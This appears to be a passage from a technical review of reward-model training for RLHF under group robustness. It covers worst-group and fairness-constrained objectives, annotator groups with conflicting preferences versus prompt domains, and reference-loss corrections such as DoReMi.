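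A better predictor was how far apart the groups lay in the model's internal representation, among examples with the same label. If two groups have nearly the same representations, training on examples from either helps with both. The researchers proved a version of this for classifiers that keep the representation fixed and train only the last layer. If, for each label, the two groups' representations differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in total variation, a distance that runs from 0 to 1, then changing the groups' shares of the training data can alter either group's accuracy by at most $2\varepsilon$ more than it alters the overall accuracy. With two large radiology models, balancing by the type or angle of the X-ray raised group accuracy by two to three percentage points, while balancing by gender or race had little effect.

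Before choosing a partition, a developer could make the same measurement on a reward model by comparing the groups' representations at the layer that feeds the score. Small distances would suggest that reweighting those groups will achieve little. However, the proof applies to groups that share a labelling rule, and annotators who disagree about the same responses do not share one. Their groups could have identical representations while their labels push the model's scores in opposite directions.

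## Grouping by who gave the preference

A reward model can perform poorly on one group of annotators for two different reasons, and giving that group more weight addresses only one of them.

A group of annotators may be under-represented. Suppose older annotators often judge answers about pensions and younger annotators rarely do, but both would agree on which answers are good. One reward model could then serve everyone. Its mistakes on the older group would come from having too few relevant pairs, or from shortcuts that work for the majority. Giving the older group's pairs more weight can help.

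Or the group may have different preferences. If older annotators like short answers and younger annotators like long answers to the same prompts, the training data contain the same text with opposite labels. A model that gives each answer a single score can't match both preferences, whatever its weights.

### When two groups want opposite things

Take a prompt that a language model could answer briefly or at length. Of the annotators, 80% belong to a group that always chooses the long answer, and 20% to a group that always chooses the short one. (The example is invented.) The reward model sees the prompt and the answers but not who is judging. If the long answer outscores the short one by a margin $m$, the two groups' losses are

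$$L_{\text{majority}}(m) = \log(1 + e^{-m}), \qquad L_{\text{minority}}(m) = \log(1 + e^{m})$$

| Training objective | Margin $m$ | Majority's loss | Minority's loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 1.39 | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.50 |
| Worst-group loss | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Average training matches the overall rate of choices, so the margin is $\log(0.8/0.2) = \log 4 = 1.39$. Minimax training gives a margin of 0, because any other margin raises one group's loss above 0.69. The reward model then scores the two answers equally, as it would have with no training on this prompt, so its scores reflect neither group's preference.

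The effect on the finished language model can be large. In reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the original model, the best policy multiplies the odds of a long answer against a short one by $e^{m/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. With $m = \log 4$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is $4^{10}$, or about a million. A language model that originally wrote long and short answers equally often would write long ones almost every time, although a fifth of the annotators never chose them. With $m = 0$ the odds don't change, so which group gets the answers it prefers depends on how often the original model wrote long ones.

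Group size does not affect the minimax result, so the margin would still be 0 if the minority were 1% or 45% of the annotators. As with the length-only model, even if the groups are not unanimous, the margin is 0 whenever one group chooses the long answer more than half the time and the other less than half. If both groups lean the same way, minimax training gives the margin of the more evenly divided group.

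Real groups agree on many prompts, and minimax training can keep the full margin on those pairs. But it equalizes the groups' mean losses over all their pairs, so a group's loss on unrelated prompts can change which answer wins on the contested ones. Suppose half of each group's pairs are contested as above, and the lowest achievable loss on the other half is 0.20 for the majority and 0.69 for the minority, perhaps because the minority's remaining prompts are hard to judge. The two groups' mean losses are then equal at $m = -0.49$, and the short answer, which the minority prefers, wins.

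Ramesh and colleagues ran a small synthetic test of a milder conflict. Two equally large groups valued the same four features of a response, but one group weighted the second and fourth features three times as heavily as the first and third, and the other group did the reverse. The model could not distinguish the groups. Worst-group DPO gave the best results for the worse-served group. A version with a squared-error loss also lowered the worst group's loss, but its top-ranked responses were worse for the worse-served group than those from ordinary training, which Ramesh and colleagues attributed to overfitting.

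Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proved a general result about average training on groups that differ. A single reward model fitted to everyone's choices converges to the population's average preferences. The distance between its parameters and those of a reward model for group $u$ alone is at least

$$\frac{\epsilon\,(1 - \eta(u))}{4D}$$

where $\eta(u)$ is the group's share of the feedback, $D$ limits the size of the model's input features, and $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive the group is. With two groups, $\epsilon$ is the total variation distance between their preferences. More data does not shrink this gap, and it is widest for small groups with unusual tastes.

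A related bound for the finished language model, which Chakraborty and colleagues call an impossibility result, does not rule out one model that serves both a majority and a minority. In their illustration, the majority wants film reviews with positive sentiment and doesn't care about length, while the minority wants concise reviews and doesn't care about sentiment. A language model trained on a single reward wrote very positive reviews and ignored length, although short, positive reviews would have satisfied both groups. The bound measures distance from each group's own reward, and a reward that counts both features can differ from both groups' rewards and still serve both groups. Giving the minority more weight could plausibly have helped here, unlike in the example with long and short answers.

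### Telling the reward model whose preference it is predicting

If the reward model receives the annotator's group as an input, the groups' preferences no longer conflict in training. The model can learn a positive margin for the group that likes long answers and a negative one for the group that likes short answers, so both losses can fall close to zero. This also leaves minimax training little to improve, since group weights matter little once a model can fit every group separately.

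In their experiment with five countries, Ramesh and colleagues named the country in the prompt. They used GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,554 multiple-choice survey questions on subjects such as politics, religion and technology. The dataset records the percentage of people in each country who gave each answer. They had 572 examples from Nigeria, 570 from Egypt, 376 from India, 309 from China and 712 from Japan. The country's most popular answer was the chosen response, and another answer picked at random was the rejected one. A narrow plurality therefore counted as much as near-unanimity, which removes disagreement within a country from the data. They first fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, on the popular answers. They then compared ordinary preference training with the worst-group version, using the squared-error variant of DPO for both.

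Over five runs, worst-group training lowered the highest group loss on the test questions, raised the lowest group accuracy and narrowed the gap between the best and worst groups. Groups 2 and 5 started out behind, and the algorithm moved weight to them from the other three. The plots label the groups only by number. If the numbers follow the order of countries in the appendix, the two worst groups were Egypt and Japan. Japan has the most data of the five, and China, which has the least, would be among the groups that did well. Weighting by inverse size would then have given Japan the least weight, even though it was one of the two worst groups. Ramesh and colleagues attribute the two groups' poor results to the underlying language model, which was already worse at their answers before preference training.

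This result is useful for understanding groups that are hard to learn, but less so for groups that disagree, because the prompt names the country ("people in Egypt" or "people in Japan") and the model can give a different answer for each. The test sets were also small. Ramesh and colleagues held out 10% of the data, which is about 31 questions for China and 71 for Japan.

Experiments with actual reward models give better evidence that identity resolves conflicts. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) studied personalized reward models, which take a user's identity or past choices as input along with the prompt. It grouped users by how common their preferences are, not by demographics. In DSP, one of its two datasets, every user has one of five types of preference. Two types are common, with 60% and 25% of users, and three are rare, with 5% each. The table shows the percentage of users' choices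 that each reward model predicted correctly.

| Reward model | DSP, rare | DSP, common | PersonalLLM, rare | PersonalLLM, common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no user information | 31.5 | 78.8 | 56.7 | 87.9 |
| Personalized (P-RLHF) | 69.7 | 78.4 | 70.3 | 89.3 |
| With extra weight on rare users | 72.7 | 76.4 | 73.3 | 90.1 |
| PAFO | 74.5 | 78.7 | 75.0 | 91.1 |

The ordinary model did far worse than chance on DSP's rare users because it had learned what most people like, and these users often wanted the opposite. When the model also received information about who was choosing, its accuracy on rare users more than doubled, while its accuracy on common users fell by less than half a point. Giving rare users extra weight then added only about three points for them, and on DSP it lowered accuracy on common users by two points. Personalization is not always enough, since two other personalized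 methods, VPL and GPO, reached only 31% and 34% on DSP's rare users.

PAFO is designed to improve accuracy for rare users without reducing it for the others. It first trains a personalized reward model on everyone, then continues training copies of it on each rare group. These specialists do well on their own group and badly elsewhere. On DSP, a specialist reached 82.7% on the rare users and 49.4% on the common ones. PAFO then trains one model to reproduce, for every pair, the margin given by the specialist for that user's group, while still fitting the actual choices. The finished model needs the user's identity and history but no group label. Zhao and colleagues didn't include worst-group training among their baselines, so their results can't show whether it would do better or worse than PAFO.

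### Separate reward models and one language model

A developer who wants one language model for everybody can't avoid the conflict by telling the reward model about it. The language model still has to write something. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore train a reward model $r_u$ for each group and move the worst-case comparison to the next stage, where the language model $\pi$ learns to maximize the lowest group's average reward:

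$$\max_\pi \; \min_u \; \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The last term is the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. If the annotators' groups are unknown, the method infers them from the annotators' choices with an expectation-maximization algorithm, which fits the groups and their reward models together. These groups reflect shared preferences and may not match any demographic category.

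Training the language model on the lowest group's reward differs from minimax training of one reward model because it can find a compromise. Suppose the majority's reward model gives a long answer 2 points, a short answer 0, and a short answer followed by optional detail 1.5. The minority's reward model gives them 0, 2 and 1.5. The average reward, weighted 80 to 20, is highest for the long answer, at 1.6. The lowest group's reward is 0 for the long answer, 0 for the short answer, and 1.5 for the short answer with optional detail. Ignoring the penalty, the language model therefore learns to write the short answer with optional detail.

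These comparisons assume that both models score on the same scale, which preference data cannot guarantee. Adding a large enough constant to all the majority's scores would not change the majority model's loss, but it would make the minority look like the worst-off group on every prompt. The developer first has to set a common zero point, for example by subtracting each model's average score on the original language model's responses. Even then, score differences will tend to be smaller for a group whose annotators choose less consistently.

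The other weakness is that each reward model learns from only one group's pairs. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes and found that the method needed a minority of about 20% to bring the two groups near parity. The paper instead lets the groups share most of what they learn, by placing a common layer $B$ between the language model's internal features and the scores. Group $u$'s reward parameters are then $B w_u$. All the pairs train $B$, and only the short vector $w_u$, which sets how much each shared trait counts, is specific to the group.

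They tested this with simulated annotators. In the film-review task, the majority wanted concise reviews, and the minority's score was 70% positive sentiment and 30% conciseness. In a mathematics task, both groups gave correctness a weight of 20%, but the majority gave the other 80% to brevity and the minority gave it to step-by-step explanation. The table shows how the finished language model's responses scored on the minority's true standard. Training with the true rewards reached 0.808 on the reviews and 0.415 on the mathematics.

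| Minority share | Reviews, separate models | Reviews, shared layer | Maths, separate models | Maths, shared layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

The shared layer was better for every minority size on the reviews, and for minorities of up to 10% on the mathematics. With larger minorities, separate models did better on the mathematics, both on this score and on the share of head-to-head comparisons won against the model trained with true rewards. The paper's text describes the shared version as dominant on the second measure, but its table contradicts this. The results on the mathematics may differ because brevity and step-by-step explanation conflict, so that borrowing from the majority helps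 when the minority has hardly any data but hurts once it has enough of its own. This remains a guess, because the two tasks also used different models and different numbers of shared traits.

### Constraining the gap between groups

The worst-group loss lowers the highest group loss and pays no direct attention to the distance between groups. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, do the reverse. Their method, FARO, keeps the average loss and adds a limit on how far apart the groups may be. Let $q_i$ be the average probability that the reward model gives to the responses that group $i$ actually chose. The simplest version, which they call demographic parity, requires

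$$|q_1 - q_i| \le \gamma_i$$

for every group $i$, where group 1 serves as the reference and $\gamma_i$ is a tolerance. A second version, equalized odds, compares groups separately on the pairs that the model ranks correctly and on those it ranks incorrectly. The third, counterfactual fairness, compares them within each level of an attribute that the developer does allow to matter, such as education. During training, a penalty on each constraint grows for as long as the gap exceeds the tolerance. Choi and colleagues prove that the remaining violation is small if training runs long enough, with a guarantee that weakens as the smallest group shrinks.

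If $q$ is 0.80 for one group and 0.60 for another, a reward model can satisfy the constraint by lowering $q$ for the first group, with no benefit to the second. The average loss discourages this but doesn't rule it out, and doing it doesn't reduce the worst-group loss. When groups have opposite preferences, the constraint and the worst-group loss lead to the same result. In the example with long and short answers, $q$ is $\sigma(m)$ for the majority and $\sigma(-m)$ for the minority, and these are equal only if $m = 0$.

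Choi and colleagues trained reward models from three small language models on PRISM, a collection of preferences that records the annotators' demographics. They tested them on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. Some of these questions are ambiguous, and the right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information. Demographic parity lowered the bias score on the ambiguous questions from 14.7 to 6.8 for Gemma-2-2b, from 11.9 to 9.2 for Phi-3-Mini and from 11.4 to 9.1 for Qwen-2.5-1.5B. Accuracy on these questions hardly changed for Gemma and Qwen, and rose by about four points for Phi. In a second test, the reward model picked the least toxic of ten responses to prompts that mention a demographic group. The improvement over the original model was large for Gemma and small for the other two.

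However, the comparison is with the original language models, not with reward models trained on PRISM without the constraints, so ordinary preference training might have produced part of the improvement. There was also no comparison with worst-group training.

### The annotator, the writer and the person in the prompt

FARO's experiments also combine two kinds of demographic group. PRISM groups preference pairs by who gave the preference, while BBQ's groups describe the people in the question. If a 67-year-old annotator compares two answers about whether a 25-year-old applicant is reliable, "age" could refer to either person. Choi and colleagues' definitions allow both readings, since the sensitive attribute may describe the user or the content of the prompt.

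Misjudging what older annotators prefer and rewarding stereotypes about older people are different faults in a reward model. A model can be equally accurate for annotators of every age and still be prejudiced against older people, if annotators of every age share that prejudice. Conversely, a model that never stereotypes anyone could still predict young annotators' preferences much better than older annotators'. FARO's results suggest that training with one kind of group can improve a measure based on the other, but they don't show why.

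Several of the fairness results on classifiers use groups based on the text or its writer, rather than on the annotator or user. Alloula and colleagues grouped online comments by what the text mentions, and Zhou and colleagues grouped tweets by the writer's dialect. A reward model can infer both kinds of group from the text, at least roughly, so they are more like prompt domains than annotator groups. A developer who cites these results to support grouping by annotator is relying on evidence about a different partition.

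### How well demographics predict judgements

If annotators' demographics do little to predict their choices once the text is known, there is little conflict between demographic groups to resolve. Reweighting the groups also can't change much, because every group labels the same text in much the same way. Unless the groups judge different prompts, a demographic partition would behave rather like a random one.

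*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025), the largest of the tests considered here, found that annotators' demographics had little predictive power. The study combined five datasets in which people had rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. Together they contain about 147,000 ratings by 2,614 annotators, with each annotator's age, gender, race and education. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, with the kind of prediction layer that reward models use, to predict how a particular person had rated a particular text.

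When the annotators in the test data had also appeared in training, adding their demographics improved the predictions. Giving each annotator an arbitrary ID number improved them much more, and adding demographics to the ID gave no substantial further improvement. When the test annotators were new, demographics gave a negligible improvement over the text alone. Demographics had helped because a rare combination of attributes can identify a person, which let the model learn the habits of individuals. Most of the benefit went to annotators whose combination was unique in the test data, while those with common combinations saw little or no consistent improvement.

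Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, argue the opposite, that single attributes are too crude and richer combinations are informative. They are responding partly to a 2023 study led by Orlikowski, which gave a toxicity classifier separate layers for annotator groups, one attribute at a time. That classifier did no better than a model without such layers or one with randomly shuffled groups. Zhang and Çöltekin used the same toxicity data and a hate-speech dataset, and included political ideology and sexuality among the attributes. Their method also learns to place annotators who give similar labels close together. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and run from 0 to 1.

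| Model | Hate speech | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Text only, trained on majority votes | 0.415 | 0.486 |
| Separate output for each annotator | 0.608 | 0.543 |
| Text and demographics, simple encoding | 0.687 | 0.616 |
| Text and demographics, their method | 0.725 | 0.645 |

The gains are large, but the experiment's design weakens them as evidence. The text-only model was trained on majority votes but tested on individual labels, which explains part of its deficit. The model with a separate output for each annotator often had only about 20 labels or fewer to train each output. Most importantly, Zhang and Çöltekin split the data by text, so the same people appear in both the training and test sets. Of the 2,316 annotators in the hate-speech data, 2,315 appear in the training set and 2,263 in the test set, so at least 2,262 appear in both. For toxicity, the corresponding figures imply an overlap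 of at least two thirds. With seven or eight attributes, many combinations will be rare or unique, so the model could again be recognizing individuals. Testing the same method on new annotators would resolve much of this doubt.

Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge a contrary result from 2023, in which Fleisig and colleagues found that demographics helped more than annotator IDs. Orlikowski and colleagues' annotators were all from the United States, and all of these studies concern ratings of single texts, not choices between two responses. Demographics can also have weak effects on average but strong ones on particular subjects. For example, research cited by Zhang and Çöltekin found that conservative annotators are more likely than others to rate African American English as toxic. For a typical preference dataset, it is safest to assume that age or gender alone will predict few choices,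 and that most exceptions will be on prompts where the attribute is relevant.

### Fair treatment as a separate reason

Demographic groups may still matter for reasons of fairness. A developer may think it wrong for a reward model to be right about 85% of young people's choices and 70% of old people's, whatever the cause of the gap. A language model trained on those scores will suit old people less well, even if the gap arises only because their preferences are harder to predict. Chakraborty and colleagues appeal to a similar principle from social choice theory, the egalitarian rule, which judges an outcome by how the worst-off group fares. On this view, predictive power affects which remedy will work, but not whether the gap needs one.

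The argument is sound, but it supports a goal, not a training method. Minimax training over age groups may not reduce the gap if the cause is a shortcut, as happened with the second attribute in the experiments by Alloula and colleagues. If the groups want opposite things, minimax training may equalize their losses by making the reward model give both responses similar scores, which helps neither group. If one group's labels are noisier, training may favour that group where the two disagree for that reason alone. Finally, equal losses for older and younger annotators mean little for older users if the older annotators are a few retired graduates who don't represent them.

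It makes sense to measure a reward model's accuracy for every demographic group the developer cares about, even if training uses a different partition. Accuracy well below 50% on a group, like the 31% on DSP's rare users, is a strong sign of opposed preferences. The developer can then give the model the user's group or identity, or look for responses that both sides accept. If accuracy on a group is middling, the cause may instead be too little data or a shortcut the model learned, and reweighting is more likely to help.

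Training directly on demographic groups also gives power to whoever chooses the groups. Under average loss, a group's influence depends on how many pairs it supplies. Under worst-group loss, any listed group that opposes the others can pull a margin to zero, whether it supplies 40% of the pairs or 1%. The same people lose that influence if the partition merges them into a larger group. A developer who lists age bands but not religions therefore lets the over-65s block a majority preference without giving religious minorities the same power.

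## Grouping by prompt domain

Prompt domains such as code, safety and chat rarely produce conflicting labels, because their prompts hardly overlap. Annotator groups can conflict more directly, by labelling the same pair of responses in opposite ways. A reward model takes the prompt as input, so it can learn to score working programs highly in one domain and careful refusals highly in another. The problem is usually that it learns some domains less well than others. A rare domain adds little to the average loss, and a hard one may need more training than it gets, so the finished model can be good at judging chat but poor at judging code.

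A domain can have a high loss because training neglects it or because its labels are hard to predict, so loss alone does not identify the neglected domains. Giving a neglected domain more weight seems the obvious fix, and it need not make the model much worse on other domains.

### How much domains compete

One reward model can be useful in several domains. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model by reinforcement learning on 5,000 prompts, using an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model to score the responses. Replacing half of the mathematics prompts with chat prompts left accuracy on a mathematics benchmark almost unchanged (78.6% against 78.8%) and raised the length-adjusted win rate on a chat benchmark from 34.3% to 54.0%. The experiment measures the language model rather than the reward model, but the result would be hard to explain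 if the reward model's scores were useful in only one domain.

Small reward models have more trouble. In *Tiny Reward Models*, Pan (2025) trained separate models for chat, reasoning and safety, and compared them with a single model trained on all the data. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models.

| Model | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
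| Separate models, 400 million parameters each | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
| One model, 400 million parameters | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| Separate models, 150 million parameters each | 73.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 78.4 |

The three models in the last row together have about as many parameters as the single model above, and they do better overall. But Pan tuned the training settings for each domain separately, which accounts for some of the advantage. These models also take both responses as input together, while an ordinary reward model scores each response on its own.

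Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, describe how domains interfere. Let $g_d$ be the gradient of domain $d$'s loss and $\lambda_d$ the domain's weight. After one training step of size $\eta$ on all the domains together, the loss on domain $e$ changes by about

$$\Delta L_e \approx -\eta \Big[ \lambda_e \lVert g_e \rVert^2 + \sum_{d \neq e} \lambda_d \langle g_e, g_d \rangle \Big]$$

The first term is the progress from the domain's own data. Each remaining term helps if the two domains' gradients point in similar directions and hurts if they point in opposite ones, so a domain with little weight can get worse while the other domains improve.

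Su and colleagues train generative reward models, which write a critique of both responses before naming the better one. Their base model judged 71.9% of safety pairs correctly. Accuracy on these pairs fell to 68.9% after training on mathematics and to 68.0% when they added code, then rose to 82.2% when they added safety data. The rows of their table appear to be cumulative, since the paper measures each drop from the row above. Adding safety data lowered mathematics accuracy by 1.3 points, but it still ended six points above the base model's. The domains therefore competed mildly, and safety accuracy gained most from including safety data.

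### Where the domain label comes from

The survey *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that a domain is not an intrinsic attribute of a data point. Domain differs in this way from an annotator's age, which is, at least in principle, a fact about the annotator. The survey also finds that existing comparisons don't establish any one definition of domain as generally preferable.

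The easiest way to group pairs is by source dataset, which requires no judgement, but one dataset can cover many topics. A topic classifier assigns each prompt to a topic from a fixed list. The resulting groups are easy to interpret, but some prompts end up in the wrong one. Pan used benchmark categories, so that the training groups match the evaluation groups. These categories can be coarse. For example, RewardBench's reasoning category combines mathematics and code, so a model could improve on one without improving on the other.

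Clustering can group texts without a list of topics by putting together those with similar embeddings, the numerical summaries that a language model produces. In their experiment with DPO, Jian and Yang clustered embeddings of both prompts and responses, so their groups are not purely prompt domains. In *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023) did not group by topic. While training a language model by reinforcement learning, they also trained a classifier to split the data into two groups whose rewards differed as much as possible. This tends to separate easy examples from difficult ones, regardless of topic.

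These methods can put the same pair in different groups. Suppose a user asks for a program that records a colleague's keystrokes and hides from antivirus software. A topic classifier would probably label the prompt as code. Grouping by benchmark category would put the pair in safety, which in RewardBench tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. Grouping by source would put it with the rest of its source dataset. A clustering algorithm might group it with other programming prompts if it uses only the prompt, and with other refusals if it also uses the responses.

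Whether requests for spyware are grouped under code or safety matters because the best response to them is a refusal, while the best response to most code prompts is a working program. Suppose 20 of 1,000 code pairs are spyware requests, and the reward model prefers the spyware every time. If its loss is 2.5 on those pairs and 0.25 on the rest, the mean for code is 0.295, which looks acceptable. Giving code more weight would not help much, because it would increase the weight of the other 980 pairs in the same proportion. If the 20 pairs were instead in a safety group of 200, with a loss of 0.25 on the others, that group's mean would be 0.475 and its weight would start to rise. As the survey points out, a better method of choosing weights cannot recover distinctions that the partition has removed.

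Every pair must go into exactly one group, so a developer needs a rule for pairs that fit several. One reasonable rule is to check for harmful requests first and assign topics afterwards, because this groups together pairs in which the same kind of response should be preferred.

Domain labels can also be unusable when the data is spread too unevenly across them. *Data Mixing Agent* (2025), which covers further training of language models on raw text, divided its data either into 26 domains or into two by source. It could use both divisions for mathematics but used only the two-way split for code, partly because the code was so unevenly spread over the 26 domains.

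### The loss that no model can remove

Suppose that on every safety pair, 30% of annotators would choose the response that the other 70% reject, and that 5% of code labels are simply wrong. A perfect reward model would predict these rates exactly. If a share $p$ of the labels goes against the usual choice, its loss is

$$H(p) = -p \log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

This gives irreducible losses of 0.61 for safety and 0.20 for code. No amount of training can bring the loss on new pairs below these values. A model can reach a lower loss on the training pairs by memorizing their labels, but it learns nothing useful by doing so.

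If a model has a loss of 0.62 on safety and 0.45 on code, minimax training moves weight to safety because its loss is higher, even though the safety loss can fall by only 0.01 and the code loss by 0.25. If the two domains start with equal weights and the step size is 0.01, code has only 0.6% of the weight after the 0.17 gap in loss has lasted for 3,000 steps.

Even a code loss of 0.60 would not affect the worst-group loss. If a model with that loss gives the correct program the same lead in every pair, the lead is only about 0.22 points. The model then predicts a 55% chance that annotators will choose the correct program, when the true figure is 95%. With unlimited training, a large enough model could reach the best loss in both domains with any positive weights. But developers usually make a single pass through the data, and in that time the model learns very little from a domain with less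 than 1% of the weight.

The irreducible loss for safety also depends on how the disagreement is distributed across pairs, so a developer cannot calculate it from the overall rate of dissent alone. Suppose annotators split evenly on 60% of the safety pairs and agree completely on the rest. Again 30% of the labels go against the usual choice (counting half the labels on evenly split pairs), but a model that can recognize the evenly split pairs reaches a loss of 0.42.

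### Subtracting a reference loss

The remedy is to compare each group with what is achievable there. If $b_g$ is an estimate of the best possible loss on group $g$, the objective becomes

$$\min_\theta \max_g \big( L_g(\theta) - b_g \big)$$

The quantity in brackets is called the excess loss. In the example it is 0.01 for safety and 0.25 for code, so the weight moves to code.

Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, introduced this correction for language models trained on several topics. They mixed restaurant reviews with news in training and measured perplexity, the exponential of the mean loss per word (lower is better), on reviews alone. Ordinary training on reviews alone gave a perplexity of 32, and training on a mixture with 90% news gave 43.

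Oren and colleagues sorted the sentences into ten topics with latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that finds words that tend to occur together. They trained for the worst mixture of topics, with a limit on how far any topic's share could grow. They estimated how predictable each topic was by fitting it with a simple model that predicts each word from the one before. Their method lowered the perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points.

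Both the topic groups and the reference loss, which corrects for difficulty, were necessary. Without the reference loss, training concentrated almost entirely on news, which is harder to predict, and the model did poorly on reviews. Perplexity rose above 80 without the topics, because the worst case could then consist entirely of garbled sentences.

In *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) used the same idea to choose the mixture of text for training a large language model. They first trained a small reference model in the ordinary way, then trained a second model of the same size with group DRO on the excess loss across 22 domains, which they defined by source. They kept only the second model's domain weights, averaged over the run, and used them to sample the data for a model about 30 times larger.

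With the new mixture, the large model improved on all 22 domains and needed 2.6 times fewer training steps to match the original mixture's accuracy on other tasks. General web text rose from 11% to 61% of the data, while scientific papers from one large archive fell from 11% to 0.4%. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable domains need few examples and very unpredictable ones offer little to learn. Using only the second model's loss or only the reference model's loss did not give the same gains. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) includes the method among its baselines.

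One result from Xie and colleagues suggests that training a reward model directly with group DRO may work poorly. When their second model had a billion parameters, it did worse than an ordinary model of the same size on all 22 domains. But a new model trained on data sampled with the second model's domain weights beat the ordinary one on 19 of them. They suspect that changing how often a domain appears works better than multiplying its loss. For a reward model, this would mean using group DRO only to find the domain weights, then training a new model on preference pairs sampled with those weights.

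### When the reference is poor

As Oren and colleagues note, an error in the reference losses has no effect if it is the same in every group, because subtracting a constant from all the excess losses doesn't change which one is largest. Errors that differ between groups can put the most weight on the wrong group, as the table shows for the model with a loss of 0.62 on safety and 0.45 on code.

| Reference | Reference loss, safety | Reference loss, code | Excess, safety | Excess, code | Weight moves to |
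|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.45 | Safety |
| Exact | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.25 | Code |
| Too high by 0.05 in both | 0.66 | 0.25 | −0.04 | 0.20 | Code |
| Undertrained on code | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.01 | −0.05 | Safety |
| Memorized its safety pairs | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.25 | Safety |

An undertrained reference model is probably the most common problem. If average training fits code poorly, a reference model trained the same way on the same data will fit it poorly too. Its high loss makes the domain look unpredictable, so the correction hides the failure it was meant to reveal. Xie and colleagues found that training a new reference on the improved mixture helped on one of their two datasets, and that the weights settled within three rounds. Another option is to train a separate reference for each domain, which was much more accurate in Pan's experiments than a shared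 model of the same size. Either way, the developer should measure the reference losses on pairs that the reference model did not train on.

For preference data, agreement between annotators also gives an estimate of the irreducible loss without a reference model. If two annotators judge each pair independently, and a share $p$ of annotators dissents on every pair, the two agree with probability $1 - 2p(1-p)$. That is 58% for the safety domain above and 90.5% for code. If dissent varies from pair to pair, the same agreement rates imply a somewhat lower irreducible loss, but it still lies between 0.58 and 0.61 for safety and between 0.13 and 0.20 for code. These ranges are narrow enough to show that code has more room to improve. Only a sample of each domain needs double labels, but the sample has to be large enough to measure agreement well.

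Xie and colleagues' algorithm can bring back part of the problem because it replaces each token's negative excess loss with zero. If a model's loss is 0.3 above the reference on half of a noisy domain's tokens and 0.3 below it on the other half, the mean excess is 0, but replacing the negative values with zero raises it to 0.15. The same would happen with preference pairs. Taking the mean over the domain before replacing negative values avoids this.

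Subtracting a reference loss also treats disagreement between annotators as unavoidable loss. This is harmless if the contested labels are careless. But if most of the 30% who dissent on safety come from one community, the correction dismisses that community's objections. A reward model that does not take the annotator's identity as input cannot avoid this loss, so addressing their objections requires one of the remedies for conflicting annotator groups.

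### From equal weights to learned weights

Early reward models combined domains without weighting them. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a main dataset with about 96,000 comparisons from conversations in which annotators chose the more helpful response and 44,000 from attacks in which they tried to provoke harmful ones. Every comparison counted equally. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness data predicted annotators' choices with well-calibrated probabilities, while one trained on the mixture was slightly under-confident.

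The researchers later had difficulty training one assistant to be both helpful and harmless, and they blamed how they had collected the data. Helpfulness conversations continued from the better response, while attack conversations continued from the more harmful one, so the attack data rarely showed a conversation improving. Weighting the two domains differently could not have added more attack conversations that improved.

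*Safe RLHF* (2023) tested weights between helpfulness and harmlessness when training the language model, rather than the reward model. It combined each response's helpfulness and harm scores, using seven fixed weights on harm from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less, or of 5 or more, improved one objective at the other's expense. Weights of 1 and 2 worked better, but not as well as adjusting the weight during training according to how harmful the responses were. Because these weights apply to two scores for the same response, the result provides little evidence about how to weight domains in a reward model's training data.

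Jian and Yang tested minimax weights directly on six clusters of text, though they used DPO. The data were short texts labelled by emotion, and artificial reward functions generated the preferences. Weighting the clusters hardly changed worst-group accuracy for either language model.

On the smaller model, group weighting alone reached 76.8%, while the component that protects against changes in the prompts reached 80.4%, even though the test changed the mix of groups and not the prompts. Clusters of similar text may not have separated the pairs the model got wrong from those it got right, in which case weighting them would have had little effect. Differences in irreducible loss between the clusters could also have misdirected the weights, since the method subtracts no reference loss.

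A developer can choose domain weights that improve performance on a trusted set of examples, instead of looking for the worst domain. *DreamPRM* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for questions about images, using a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. The training target for a step is the share of attempts continuing from it that reach the right answer, so the loss is a squared error and there are no preference pairs. The method alternates between training the reward model on 15 datasets with their current weights and adjusting those weights to lower the loss on a separate, higher-quality dataset.

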